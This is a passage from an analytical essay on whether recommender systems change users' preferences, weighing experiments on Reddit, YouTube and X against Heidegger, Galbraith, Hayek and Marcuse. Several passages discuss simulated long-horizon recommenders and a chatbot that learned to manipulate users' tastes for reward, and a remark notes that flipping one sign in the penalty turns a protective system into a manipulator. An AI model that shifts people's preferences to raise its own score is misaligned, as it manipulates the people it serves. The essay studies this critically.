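Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, similarly divide the problem into the steps of a loop, in which people's engagement affects what a recommender shows, which affects what they think, which in turn affects their engagement. They conclude that each step probably exists in some form, though its effects may be small and depend on context. But studies measured the steps so differently that together they didn't provide evidence for the whole loop. Even evidence of the whole loop would not show why the system chose its recommendations, since a recommender that predicts only the next click could produce the same loop.

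### A predicted rating on a television show

Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported three early laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In one, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it out of five. The researchers showed most of them a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, falsely presented as a recommender's prediction for that person. People who saw the high number rated the episode about 0.7 standard deviations higher.

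The number had the same effect whether it appeared before or after the episode. A number shown afterwards can't affect how much someone enjoys watching, so it probably changed how people later judged the episode. The effect was weaker when the researchers described the recommender as unreliable.

In a later experiment with songs, each extra star in the recommendation also raised the amount people were willing to pay by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School.

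These experiments show that a recommender's output can change what people say they like, at least for a few minutes, but not that anyone would still like the comedy more a week later. The numbers also came from the researchers, so no algorithm had learned to choose them.

### What people watch and comment on

The evidence is strongest that recommendations change behaviour. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, measured the effect of a post's position on Reddit's largest politics forum. The way Reddit scores posts is known from an open-source copy of its code. When two posts have nearly equal scores, which one ranks higher is close to random, so comparing them isolates the effect of position. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6 per cent more comments in a given period.

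Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube using real videos and recommendations from the site. In three of their experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often under the slanted system than under the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often.

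The menus are enough to explain this apparent narrowing of tastes. Suppose someone picks at random from the slanted menus. Her first choice has a 75 per cent chance of coming from the side she started on. If she crosses over, the next menu leans the other way, so the chance falls to 62.5 per cent for her second choice, about 56 per cent for her third and 53 per cent for her fourth. The average is about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the balanced system. Random choice therefore produces a difference of 12 percentage points, as large as any that the researchers found.

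People preferred their own side, picking it about 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict. This was true under both systems, so there is little sign that the slanted one strengthened those preferences.

### Whether attitudes follow

After an average of 23 minutes on the imitation site, participants answered questions about the policy. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most groups, slanted recommendations made no detectable difference. The two exceptions were in one experiment on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

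Liu and colleagues also tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a recommender leads people to ever more extreme content. They showed some people a fixed sequence of videos that became more extreme and others a sequence that did not. The difference had no detectable effect on opinions. They did detect some persuasion among moderates, whose opinions depended on whether they watched conservative or liberal videos.

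Hostile content may matter more than one-sided content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues describe a browser extension they wrote to reorder people's own feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For one group, the extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. For another, it inserted extra posts of this kind.

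After a week, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder than their own control group. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes the effects sound more certain than they are, since both confidence intervals run from almost zero to more than 4 points.

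About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It is unclear how long the change lasted. The final survey was the day after the experiment, and by then the researchers could no longer detect the effects they had found on the anger and sadness people reported while scrolling.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares a platform's own algorithm with a feed that has no algorithm, which neither of the previous experiments did. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

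Among participants who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

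The algorithm's selection of posts probably explains the direction of the shift. It showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Participants | Time | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Slant or extremity of recommended videos | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
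| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile posts | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder, out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed to algorithm | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm to chronological feed | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |

Some of these changes are more clearly changes in preference than others. Warmth towards a group of people is a form of liking, so it fits the definition by Franklin and colleagues. People who switched to X's algorithm also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, which is a change in what they want from politics. They also thought less of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but this may only mean they had read new claims about him, true or false.

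### Why switching an algorithm off may change nothing

The result in the last row of the table is consistent with experiments that Andrew Guess and other academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiments began, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

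The algorithms may still have affected people's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that an algorithm's influence can remain after someone switches it off. In their experiment, 11.7 per cent of people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Accounts that someone follows also appear in their chronological feed. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched would now contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

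People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts they followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts that the algorithm may have introduced them to years earlier. If Facebook's users did the same, the Meta experiments compared two groups that the algorithm had already influenced.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again and measure their opinions months later. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared people who had chosen different feeds before the experiment began. The contrast remained after they adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality.

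Studies in which people leave a platform altogether give some support to the explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though this result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

### What a short experiment can miss

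An experiment that finds no effect can rule out a large, fast one. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale, so their results count against the idea that YouTube radicalises most viewers within a session. They point out that 23 minutes of exposure is long for the field. The median in recent persuasion experiments in the same journal, *PNAS*, was 101 seconds.

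A slow shift could still add up. If each daily session moved a viewer by 0.001, a twentieth of the smallest shift the researchers could reliably detect, she would have moved by 0.1 after 100 days. That is twice the largest effect of slanted recommendations in the study. A larger one-session experiment would be a poor way to find such an effect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting a shift of 0.001 instead of 0.02 would take about 400 times as many people, or roughly a million, and Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting a few thousand.

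Small shifts don't necessarily keep adding up, though. If 5 per cent of the accumulated shift fades each day, the same viewer never moves by more than 0.02, because at that point she loses as much each day as she gains. Researchers can't tell from a single session whether the shift would keep growing or level off. They would need to follow the same people for months and measure how quickly the effect fades.

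Averages can also hide a susceptible minority. If 2 per cent of viewers moved by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the average would move by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, interest in politics and use of YouTube and found none, but they say their samples could have missed a small vulnerable group.

Experiments on individual users also miss effects that reach everyone. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too. The treatment and control groups then both see angrier content, so comparing them doesn't measure this effect.

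Running an experiment for longer solves only some of these problems. The Meta experiments lasted up to three months, but their participants had already been using the algorithm. If most of its effect on them came before the experiments began, the experiments would find little further change. The most informative participants would be people who are new to a platform.

### Whether people become easier to satisfy

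Optimisation encourages these attitude changes only if they raise the optimiser's score, which is usually engagement. The 2025 Twitter audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, examined whether a feed ranked by engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would show each of 806 users and the first ten from a chronological feed, then asked the users about each tweet.

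Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Anger appeared in 62 per cent of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 52 per cent of the chronological ones. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. If engagement rises on such a platform, it may be because users have become easier to provoke rather than to satisfy.

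The audit also reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It did not reduce hostility towards the other side. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't guarantee a broader selection.

The reranking experiment on X measured attitudes and engagement in the same people, so it offers a rough check on whether showing users more hostile posts increases engagement. Users who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in the control group. They liked 5.46 per cent, compared with 4.48 per cent, and visited slightly less often. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect would be small. But the repost rate was about twice as high in the hostile group,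 and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an increase that a company would care about.

Even a clear rise in engagement would be ambiguous, because the extra hostile posts were still in people's feeds when the researchers measured it, and people may simply repost such content when they see it. To test whether the users themselves had become easier to engage, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same feed afterwards and check whether those who had seen more hostility responded to it more. The finding by Gauthier and colleagues that switching to X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations has the same problem, since an algorithm that served people's existing tastes well would also raise engagement.

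### Whether people become easier to predict

Researchers can measure narrowing tastes with entropy, which is low when a person's choices are concentrated on a few options. If a listener spends a share pᵢ of her time on genre i, the entropy of her listening is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If a listener divides her time equally among four genres, her listening has an entropy of 2 bits. If she later spends 85 per cent of her time on one genre and 5 per cent on each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits. Her listening has become easier to predict, but her tastes may not have changed. A recommender that mostly plays one genre would have this effect on someone who still likes all four.

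Moehring used people's past comments on Reddit's politics forum to model which articles they would comment on, then calculated what would happen if the site ranked posts to maximise each person's engagement. They would comment on articles from a politically narrower range of publishers, more similar to those they had engaged with before. The model assumes that ranking affects which posts people see but not what they like, so this narrowing comes entirely from what the site shows them. A similar narrowing in a platform's data would therefore not be enough to show that its users' preferences had changed.

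Falling prediction error is also ambiguous evidence that a recommender has changed a user's preferences. The error may fall because the recommender has learned more about the user, because she now has fewer options to choose from, or because the prediction itself affects her answer, as it did in the television experiment.

The effect of showing people predicted ratings is easy to work out. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the pull is linear. If t is the rating a viewer would have given by herself, p is the system's prediction and c is the strength of the pull, her actual rating is

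r = t + c(p − t).

The system's apparent error is then p − r = (1 − c)(p − t). If c is one quarter, every error shrinks by a quarter and the average squared error falls by 44 per cent, although the system has no more information about her. The system may also train on these ratings and so learn its own mistakes. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an attempt to correct the ratings afterwards by algorithm as very problematic, probably because the pull varies between people and items, and recommends preventing the bias when the ratings are collected.

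A better test would assign people at random to different recommenders and occasionally offer everyone the same menu of random items, without predicted ratings. Researchers would then forecast each person's choices from their earlier choices on these menus. All the forecasts would use the same method and the same amount of data, so the additional data a recommender collects about its users could not affect the result. If choices became easier to forecast in one group than in another, the people in that group would have changed.

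Some evidence also casts doubt on Russell's premise that people with extreme views are especially predictable. Stray and colleagues report that strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side. In one study they cite, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the New York Times website in the same month. But someone who reads widely can still choose predictably. For example, a committed conservative may open New York Times articles only when they fit his views or when he is looking for something to attack.

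### Whether the system chose the change for its gain

The invented ratings in the television experiment and the randomly chosen first videos in the YouTube experiments influenced people even though no system was optimising anything. So even a large change in users doesn't prove that a system had an incentive to cause it.

The results fit three explanations for the conservative shift on X. The posts the algorithm selected had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so it may favour posts that get an immediate response. Gauthier and colleagues also say that the algorithm's effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The algorithm may also have learned that people who become more conservative engage more later. Only this last explanation involves a reward for changing people.

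Audits of YouTube's recommendations haven't found such a strategy either. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, by the journalist Brown (2024), quotes Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers behind a study published that year, as saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do. That counts against a strategy of leading everyone to extremes, but it is weaker evidence about earlier versions of the algorithm, since YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. These audits also often rely on automated accounts, which have no opinions for a recommender to change and, Stray and colleagues warn, may not respond to content as people do.

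In an experiment, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) compared a feed ranked by engagement with feeds that moved antidemocratic posts down or removed them. Compared with people who saw the engagement feed, people felt less hostility towards the other party if their feed moved these posts down (by 0.25 standard deviations) or removed them (by 0.20). Neither alternative differed detectably from a chronological feed. The designers' choice of objective can therefore affect users' attitudes. But the feeds were fixed, so no system could learn whether making users more hostile would increase their later engagement.

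When Stray and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, the best studies of recommenders they knew of covered only one or two of the three steps in their loop. The only study they cite that modelled all three was a simulation. They propose testing each step in a separate experiment, using the same measures throughout. One experiment could use a browser extension that engages with extreme videos in the background to see how the recommendations change. Together, the experiments would establish whether the loop exists, but to test for an incentive, researchers would also have to vary the recommender's horizon.

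A study could do this by training three recommenders for several months on similar, randomly chosen groups of new users. One would be myopic, one would have an ordinary long horizon, and the third would have a long horizon but earn reward only for clicks predicted by a model of each user's original tastes.

All the users would also choose from the same neutral menus at regular intervals, so that researchers could compare their tastes without relying on what each recommender showed them. The main possible results would have different explanations:

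| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Tastes change by the same amount in all three groups | The change is a by-product of showing people content |
| Tastes change most under the ordinary long-horizon recommender | It learned to change people because this raised its reward |
| Tastes do not differ, but the ordinary long-horizon recommender gets more engagement | It serves existing tastes better |

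The second result would be more convincing if the long-horizon recommender had also given up clicks early on, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did when it showed people articles they disliked. To check this, researchers would need a record of what each system could have shown at every step and its estimate of how likely the user was to click on each item, in addition to what people saw and clicked on.

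The fixed-tastes version is the hardest to build, because it depends on an accurate model of what people originally wanted. If the model is poor, the recommender will behave differently for reasons unrelated to incentives. Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting many answers to neutral menus before the experiment starts.

Stray and colleagues note that manipulating what people think can be unethical as well as difficult. A first experiment could therefore use harmless interests, such as baking and gardening videos, and tell participants in advance that the recommendations might influence their tastes. It would probably still need a platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues' extension reordered feeds on X without such help, but they could not search all the platform's posts and had to take the extra hostile ones from other participants' feeds.

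## Whether Heidegger predicted the technical results

Heidegger described some features of the problem well, but he did not predict the results of the simulations. Several writers have applied his idea of standing reserve to the internet and to machine learning, and parts of what they describe resemble the simulated recommenders. Other writers of Heidegger's period came much closer to describing the mechanism.

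### Writers who apply Heidegger to algorithms

Carabantes (2021), in *The Internet as a Heideggerian paradigm of modern technology*, argues that the internet has, to a very high degree, all the essential properties Heidegger attributed to modern technology. One of them is that things appear as standing reserve. This puts the internet in the same category as the power station on the Rhine, but it doesn't imply that the internet changes what people want.

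Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, describes a change in two stages. Modern thinkers first divided the world into conscious subjects, who confer value, and objects, which have no value of their own. Later, people began to treat the subjects as objects too, so that everything, including human beings, became a resource to optimise. Like Heidegger, Thomson thinks this change began before modern machines, which he compares to the visible peak of a mountain range.

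Thomson credits Heidegger with correctly predicting general unease, not the technical results. In lectures that began in 1951, Heidegger called his time *bedenklich*, which Thomson translates as "alarming". Thomson thinks today's anxiety about AI and other technologies has proved Heidegger right. But a forecast of general unease is hard to get wrong, and atomic weapons were already alarming people when Heidegger gave the lectures.

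*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026), by a data scientist at the University of Virginia, comes closest to recommenders. Shakeri contrasts neural networks with Newtonian mechanics, which only describes the world, whereas a deployed recommender also shapes the behaviour it predicts. In one of his examples, a recommender that maximises engagement learns that divisive content gets clicks. But he cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, not Heidegger, for the feedback loop.

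Shakeri also uses the concept of *das Man* from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). The term, usually translated as "the They", refers to the anonymous public whose average tastes and opinions people adopt without noticing. He finds a parallel in the way many models learn. If half of a film's viewers would rate it 1 and the other half 5, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 3, a rating nobody would give. He argues that chatbots trained on the ratings of anonymous workers similarly learn to speak in an average public voice. He presents these as parallels that help practitioners reflect on their work, and does not claim that a loss function literally is "the They".

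In a popular essay for Mere Orthodoxy, Wyatt Graham applies Heidegger's idea of standing reserve to people who market themselves on Instagram, dating apps and LinkedIn. He draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who calls the smartphone a *Ge-Stell* and thinks people in the digital economy exploit themselves. Han also says smartphone users come to expect the world to fit their desires. The technical papers are about the reverse risk, that a system will make people's desires fit what it can supply.

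None of these four writers claims that Heidegger foresaw systems that change preferences to raise a score. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues show no sign of his influence either. Their paper cites nothing by him, and the closest its reference list comes to social criticism is Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. This lack of influence doesn't count against a prediction. If anything, a forecast is more impressive when it is confirmed by people who weren't trying to test it.

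### What would count as a prediction

A statement predicts a result in a useful sense if it passes four tests:

1. It is specific enough for people to agree on whether it came true.
2. It names a mechanism that would produce the result.
3. It could have turned out false.
4. It says more than other people were already saying at the time.

Suppose someone had written in 1954 that a broadcaster that is paid per listener, and can see which programmes keep people listening, will come to choose programmes that make listeners want more of the same. Suppose he had added that the effect would be stronger for broadcasters with longer contracts. The mechanism would be payment combined with feedback, and the claim would be false if broadcasters with one-year and ten-year contracts changed their listeners equally. He would have predicted something very like the simulation results without knowing anything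 about computers.

Probability makes the third test more exact. Let R be a result, such as a long-horizon recommender changing its users more than a myopic one, and let A be the account that is supposed to have predicted it. The account predicts R only if

P(R | A) > P(R | not A).

Someone might give R an even chance and find nothing in Heidegger to change that figure. Both probabilities are then 0.5, and observing R leaves Heidegger's account as credible as before.

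### The case for Heidegger

Heidegger's remark about newspapers is the best evidence in his favour. He says that the press makes a set configuration of opinion available on demand. This is a fairly specific claim about an effect on people's minds, and it could be false, for instance if readers and non-readers held equally varied opinions. It also goes beyond the obvious point that newspapers influence readers, because it treats the resulting opinion as a supply that someone can draw on.

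Heidegger also described people as orderable, and one technical result resembles this surprisingly closely. Standing reserve consists of things that can be replaced by an equivalent. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site that typically ended up with only one type of user. The site had in effect exchanged its audience for one that was easier to predict. This is closer to Heidegger's account of the radio listener, whose place in the audience matters more than his tastes, than to Russell's argument about modifying a user's mind.

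People are also interchangeable in the score most recommenders use. A personalised system distinguishes between users when choosing what to show them, but a click adds the same amount to its score whoever makes it.

Thomson quotes a remark from Heidegger's lectures of the early 1950s that sounds even more like a forecast. Heidegger says that the development of logic has produced the "electronic brain", or computer, through which "humanity's essence is adapted to fit" the way things appear in the technological age. Sanderson puts the point in more everyday terms, saying that modern life challenges people to be productive employees and to adapt to new technology.

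But Heidegger uses the "essence" of humanity to mean something closer to what makes human beings the kind of beings they are than to a list of their tastes. His remark would be no less true if everyone's tastes in music and politicians stayed the same. It suggests recommender systems mainly because modern readers already have them in mind.

His third insight is that the process can happen without ill intent. Heidegger denied that any person or group controls enframing, and the technical work shows that a system can learn to change people even though nobody asked it to and it does not understand what it is doing. This fits well with Heidegger's rejection of the press baron as an explanation.

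However, Marx had already made this point in the preface to *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that he dealt with individuals only as personifications of economic categories and did not hold the single capitalist responsible for the system. Heidegger also offers nothing to replace the press baron as the cause. An explanation that blames no one still needs a process, such as competition or selection, that produces the outcome.

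Unlike the essay on technology, *Being and Time* directly discusses likes and dislikes. Heidegger writes that people enjoy themselves, read and judge books as "they" do, and he mentions newspapers and public transport as things that make each person like the next. This implies that mass communication should make tastes more alike. The technical results are mixed. In one simulation in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, most users came to prefer the same item. But the recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained drove left-wing and right-wing users further apart, and the chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else.

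The last result is also a problem for Shakeri's reading. A model trained on the pooled ratings of strangers may well learn an average voice, but a model that can tell its users apart gets better ratings by giving each user a different voice. His description therefore fits older training methods based on paid raters better than training on users' own feedback.

### The case against

Heidegger's central claim would hold even if recommenders had no effect on preferences. A music service might learn its listeners' tastes perfectly, never alter them, and sell advertisers access to a thousand jazz fans. When one fan cancels her subscription, the service supplies another. The listeners are available on demand and interchangeable, so they are standing reserve by Heidegger's criteria. If the service then starts turning jazz fans into fans of cheaper music, they are still standing reserve. Since the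 account fits both cases, evidence that tastes have changed can't support it.

Enframing concerns how things show up, while the technical papers are about cause and effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's prediction depends on a causal link from recommendations to the user's interests, but Heidegger's argument does not need one.

Heidegger gives no reason to expect a recommender's optimisation horizon to affect how far it shifts users' preferences. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-horizon recommender shifted them much further than the myopic one. Yet both recommenders represent people in the same way and draw on the same stock of content. If one treats people as standing reserve, the other does too. Heidegger gives even less reason to expect the exception, in which a myopic system does more harm by showing clickbait.

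Shakeri points out that engineers keep the discount factor γ below 1 so that an infinite sum of rewards stays finite, not to represent mortality, and he concludes that the learner calculates without stakes. Even if this contrast with human life is sound, it applies equally to a learner with γ at 0.5 and one with γ at 0.99, so it doesn't explain why the second has more reason to change its users' preferences.

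Heidegger's remarks on opinion also do poorly on the fourth test, because others had already said more. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that conditions people to like the lives it has planned for them. An official explains that the state used to make factory workers love the countryside so that they would use public transport to visit it. But a love of nature kept no factories busy, so the state began to condition children to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require both transport and elaborate equipment. Huxley's planners want to raise consumption, and they select a preference because it does so.

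Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote more directly about the media that Heidegger had in mind. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), they discuss the film and radio companies' defence that they only give the public what it wants. They reply that the companies' products help to create the wants they satisfy, in a circle that strengthens the whole system. The book appeared two years before Heidegger's Bremen lectures and describes a loop between supply and demand that is only implicit in his newspaper example.

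Among Heidegger's claims on the subject, only those about the press and about growing similarity could have turned out false. He names no mechanism for the claim about the press. The claim about growing similarity has a mechanism of a sort, since people copy one another, but the simulations support it only under some assumptions about users. No passage in his essay or lectures on technology passes all four tests.

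### Whether a diagnosis has to forecast anything

A defender of Heidegger can reply that these are the wrong tests. A philosophical diagnosis may identify a pattern that many practices share without predicting the result of any experiment. Shakeri is careful to say that he uses Heidegger to describe what kind of entity is prone to failure, and that this does not compete with causal explanations of how a failure comes about, such as a badly chosen objective.

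That is a fair description of what Heidegger was doing, and the diagnosis is somewhat useful. A researcher who compares eight objectives for a recommender has already accepted that the system will have an objective and that people's responses will supply its score. Heidegger's account draws attention to those assumptions. It also explains why some people feel uneasy about a service that satisfies them completely and has never changed their tastes, even though nothing is wrong with such a service under the models of preference shift.

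But if the account forecasts nothing, its supporters can't present the experiments as a vindication, because it would have been just as secure if none of the simulated recommenders had changed their users' preferences. Writers on technology often want the safety of claiming only to describe how the world appears, along with the prestige of having been proved right.

Evidence could still weaken Heidegger's diagnosis if it showed that platforms do not treat their users as a replaceable stock. A forum run by volunteers who know each other, and who would close it rather than replace the members, would fit that description poorly. Such evidence comes from studying how companies and users behave, and it bears on Heidegger far more directly than the policies that a Q-learner finds in a simulation.

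### Whether the safeguards are enframing too

To protect people's preferences, the technical papers turn them into quantities. Carroll and colleagues, for example, forecast users' tastes and penalise the recommender for moving them the wrong way. The Heideggerian writers object that this may be another case of the problem it is meant to solve, because it treats a person's wants as one more variable to manage.

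Shakeri argues this about fairness, where engineers often minimise a model's error L(θ) on the condition that the disparity between two groups stays below a limit:

minimise L(θ) subject to d(G₁, G₂) ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, d measures the disparity between groups G₁ and G₂, and ε is the limit. Justice becomes a constraint in an optimisation problem, and engineers can trade it against accuracy. Shakeri accepts that such methods are important, but says they improve the calculation without addressing whether calculation is appropriate. A limit on how far a recommender may shift its users has the same form.

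Thomson makes a related point about urgent fixes in general, which he thinks may treat the symptoms of a technological problem while leaving its deeper assumptions in place or even reinforcing them. He applies this to the popular advice that people should shape AI with their values, because the advice assumes that the future is something for people to control.

There is a practical version of the criticism that doesn't depend on Heidegger. A company that wants to prevent preference shifts must forecast what each user would come to want under different recommenders, which takes a great deal of personal data. The same forecasts would be extremely useful to a manipulator. In simplified form, a protective system maximises

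E − λS,

where E is engagement, S is the predicted shift in users' preferences, and λ is how heavily the shift counts against it. With λ at 1, the system avoids changing people. With λ at −1, it seeks out ways to change them, using the same model and the same data. A government that wanted to move public opinion would have to alter only one sign, and then choose a direction.

An engineer could answer that the recommender is already running. If it changes people's tastes, it will keep doing so whether or not anyone measures the change, and refusing to measure it mostly protects the company. Engineers can also treat a preference as a variable for one purpose without believing that a person is only a set of variables, just as a doctor can record a patient's blood pressure without seeing her as a number.

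Thomson concedes much of this. He compares the situation to medicine, where the worst symptoms might kill the patient while doctors are still looking for the underlying cause. He therefore favours working on both the symptoms and the cause, and says Heidegger tended to underemphasise the need for direct remedies.

The engineer's second answer is that enframing doesn't help anyone choose between a recommender that manipulates its users and one that avoids doing so, if both count as enframing. A regulator or a parent has to make that choice, and needs to know which system changes people more.

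Technical researchers do sometimes ask whether to optimise at all. Carroll, Foote and colleagues raise that question about cases where their most cautious objective permits only inaction. Farquhar and colleagues' method still uses a causal model, but the method is meant to remove something from the system's control.

Shakeri's remedy is less convincing for recommenders than for other kinds of AI. He wants people to treat AI as equipment, like a hammer that its user stops noticing while working, and to supply the purpose and take responsibility themselves. But a hammer doesn't affect what its owner wants to build. If a recommender changes its user's purposes, ceasing to notice the recommender would only make the change harder to detect, and the user can't be relied on to supply a purpose that the system hasn't already influenced.

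He mentions other approaches that look more promising, such as giving people a right to contest a decision or involving affected communities in a system's design. These don't require anyone to quantify a person's preferences before acting, but they work better with measurements. For example, users need to know what a recommender has done to them before they can contest it.

The criticism is strongest where a number replaces a judgement. For example, no amount of data could show that the equal weights in Carroll and colleagues' penalty are right. Researchers can admit this and still measure shifts in preferences, but they can't consistently use the formula to decide which shifts are acceptable.

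### Earlier writers who named a mechanism

The idea that a supplier might create the wants it serves was a major subject of economics and social theory within a few years of Heidegger's essay.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in a rich society creates wants as well as satisfying them, which he called the "dependence effect". It creates them passively, because people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship. Economists usually justified higher production by saying that it satisfied more wants. If Galbraith was right, the wants that production creates can't justify it, because they wouldn't exist without it.

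For example, a household might have 100 wants, of which 60 are satisfied. Firms then supply 20 more goods and run advertisements that create 20 new wants for them. The household now has 80 satisfied wants, but it still has 40 unsatisfied ones. Measuring progress by counting satisfied wants, without asking where they came from, is the same mistake as judging a recommender only by clicks, or by any score that uses people's current preferences.

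Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) comes still closer to the technical work. He argued that modern products require large investments years before anyone can buy them. To avoid finding out at launch that nobody wants the product, a company tries to manage demand as well as supply. A firm that can bring a product to market in a week has much less need to do this.

Galbraith argued that the further ahead a company has to commit itself, the more it gains from influencing what its customers want, because this makes demand dependable. His argument clearly anticipates Russell's claim about predictable users. His reason differs from the one in the simulations, since his firm is trying to avoid a loss on money it has already spent, whereas a long-horizon recommender accepts a loss now for the sake of later clicks.

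Friedrich Hayek answered *The Affluent Society* in a 1961 article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that production shapes wants, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He argued that very few wants are innate, perhaps only those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want to read novels if no one had written any, but it doesn't follow that literature is worthless.

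This is a good objection to the view that a preference is suspect merely because a recommender helped produce it, and it is why freezing people's initial tastes is such a poor objective. It doesn't remove the worry about optimisers, though, because a novelist who creates a taste for her books may affect people very differently from a system that selects tastes for the clicks they produce. Hayek showed that the origin of a want doesn't settle its value, which leaves open whether the origin sometimes matters.

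Hayek also argued that no producer determines what people want, because each is only one influence among many and competitors pull in other directions. Competition also weakens the incentive to change what people want. If one firm's advertising makes people want cars in general, its rivals sell more cars too. Context swapping works on the same principle, because when one learner makes users easier to serve, another learner gets the benefit.

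A large platform has more control than the producers Hayek described. It can choose each item for each person, observe the response and try again. It also keeps many of its users for years, so it gets much of the benefit of any change it causes in them. Whether this gives it much power over what people want is an empirical question. Most studies of real users have found modest effects, so Hayek's view could still be right.

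Günther Anders and Herbert Marcuse, two of Heidegger's former students, wrote more directly than he did about how needs are produced. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), Anders described radio listeners and television viewers as unpaid home workers who, by consuming mass-produced programmes, turn themselves into the kind of people the programmes are made for. They even pay for the equipment. Anders also argued that products create needs for further products, so that people's needs come to reflect what the goods require.

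Anders describes how repeated consumption makes a consumer better suited to the product. The same process changes users' interests on the simulated news site. But he doesn't explain how a broadcaster would learn which programmes change people most profitably.

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse called needs "false" if particular social interests impose them on people to keep those people in their place. Satisfying such a need may make a person perfectly happy. Marcuse said that in the end people must decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but that their answer isn't their own as long as others are manipulating them.

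Marcuse ran into the central problem of the dynamic-reward models, which is that a changed person judges the change by her new standards. His solution was to wait for the judgement of free people. This is hard for designers to apply, because they would have to know what a person free of all influence would say, and no such person exists.

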